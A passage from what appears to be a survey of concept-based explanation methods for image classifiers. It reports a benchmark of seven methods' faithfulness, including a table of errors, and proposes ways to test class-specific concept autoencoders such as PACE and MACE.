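Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same classifier with five concepts per class. Three of them are new here. CDISCO finds concept vectors with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. MCD represents a concept by a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single vector. HU-MCD is a version of MCD that uses a segmentation model to cut out image regions.

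| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. They set no threshold for faithfulness, but even the best method misplaces a fifth of the probability on average. Four methods agree with the classifier's top class at least 98.9% of the time, yet their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628, so agreement on the top class is a poor substitute for comparing the full set of class probabilities.

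The ranking of the methods depends on the distance measure and the network. On VGG11, a shallower version of VGG-16, ICE had the highest score error of the six methods tested but the second-lowest probability error. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest errors on all three object classifiers. But on a network that recognises 40 facial attributes in CelebA, MCD got 96.6% of attributes correct, compared with 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder.

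The importances also affect the ranking. SURF uses importances as multipliers, but not every method defines them that way. CRAFT's Sobol indices have no sign, and their size has no relation to the class score. CRAFT's concept scores can't be negative either, so its surrogate can't produce a negative sum, even when the classifier predicts that an attribute is absent. This may be why CRAFT got only 19.6% of the CelebA attributes right, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

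For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the classifier's weights, which suits the surrogate. Doing the same with CRAFT's concept vectors would show how much of its error comes from the vectors and how much from the Sobol indices. The current result shows that a person can't calculate CRAFT's class scores from what CRAFT displays, but not that CRAFT found the wrong concepts.

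Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to class-specific concepts. SURF requires the score of every class on every picture, so a method with such concepts has to describe, for example, an aeroplane with concept vectors it learned only from foxes. Of the two methods that share concepts across classes, the sparse autoencoder came first and ConceptSHAP second to last, so sharing alone isn't enough to do well. MCD and HU-MCD do fairly well despite their class-specific concepts, probably because a subspace retains more of the features than a single vector.

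ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved little or got worse as the number of concepts grew, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. With many concepts, MCD was more faithful than HU-MCD, although the HU-MCD paper had claimed the opposite based on a deletion test.

### Testing class-specific autoencoders

Neither paper tested PACE, MACE, SRAE or TraNCE, and FACE was not among the seven methods in the SURF benchmark. Some of the tests could be adapted to class-specific autoencoders.

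Comparing predictions before and after reconstruction is the easiest test to transfer. For PACE, it requires new images, the trained decoders and access to the classifier's remaining layers. KL divergence or probability error then measures the change in predictions. TraNCE's Faith score already compares class scores this way, but it doesn't cover all classes.

Checking whether the classifier's prediction stays the same after reconstruction would test PACE's autoencoder but not its concepts. The decoder works from the embedding map, which can contain information that no concept vector captures. A test of the concepts would replace each embedding with the closest mixture of the pelican concept vectors before decoding. If the prediction stays the same after the ordinary reconstruction but changes after this one, the autoencoder has preserved information the classifier needs that the concept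 vectors don't capture.

A test like SURF also needs a number for each concept's presence and a signed relevance in units of the class score. Suppose "beak" has a presence of 0.5 and a relevance of 8, and "water" has a presence of 0.6 and a relevance of 5. With a constant of 1, the surrogate's pelican score is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, to compare with the classifier's score of, say, 9. Cosine similarity would be a poor measure of presence because a faint beak would add as much to the score as a bold one.

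The published form of SURF also applies only to a final linear layer, so its surrogate would fit ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer. VGG-16 has three dense layers with non-linear steps between them, and a weighted sum of concepts may not reproduce its scores, however good the concepts are. The general definition still applies, but someone has to choose another surrogate and show that a person could follow it.

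MACE includes a suitable surrogate. It estimates the probability of each class by summing its relevances, and the sum uses everything the user sees. One could compare these estimates with the classifier's probabilities on images not used in training or pruning. Because MACE estimates each class separately, its probabilities needn't add up to 1, so each class would have to be compared separately. SRAE's weighted sum of five x-features could be compared with the classifier's class scores in the same way.

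Testing all classes would require running every picture through every autoencoder, and AWA2's animals would need 50 autoencoders. Many of these would be processing animals that were not in their training data, which Kumar and Ahuja blame for large errors. Someone who wants to understand only the pelican class could test only the pelican score. The test pictures should then include albatrosses and other birds that the classifier confuses with pelicans, because an explanation that fits only pictures of pelicans can't show why an albatross received a high pelican score.

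The randomisation check is easy to add because it requires no retraining. One could shuffle the relevances among a class's concepts, then replace the concept vectors with random ones of the same length, repeating the test after each change. If shuffling the relevances doesn't change the error, the test cannot show whether PACE or MACE ranks its concepts correctly.
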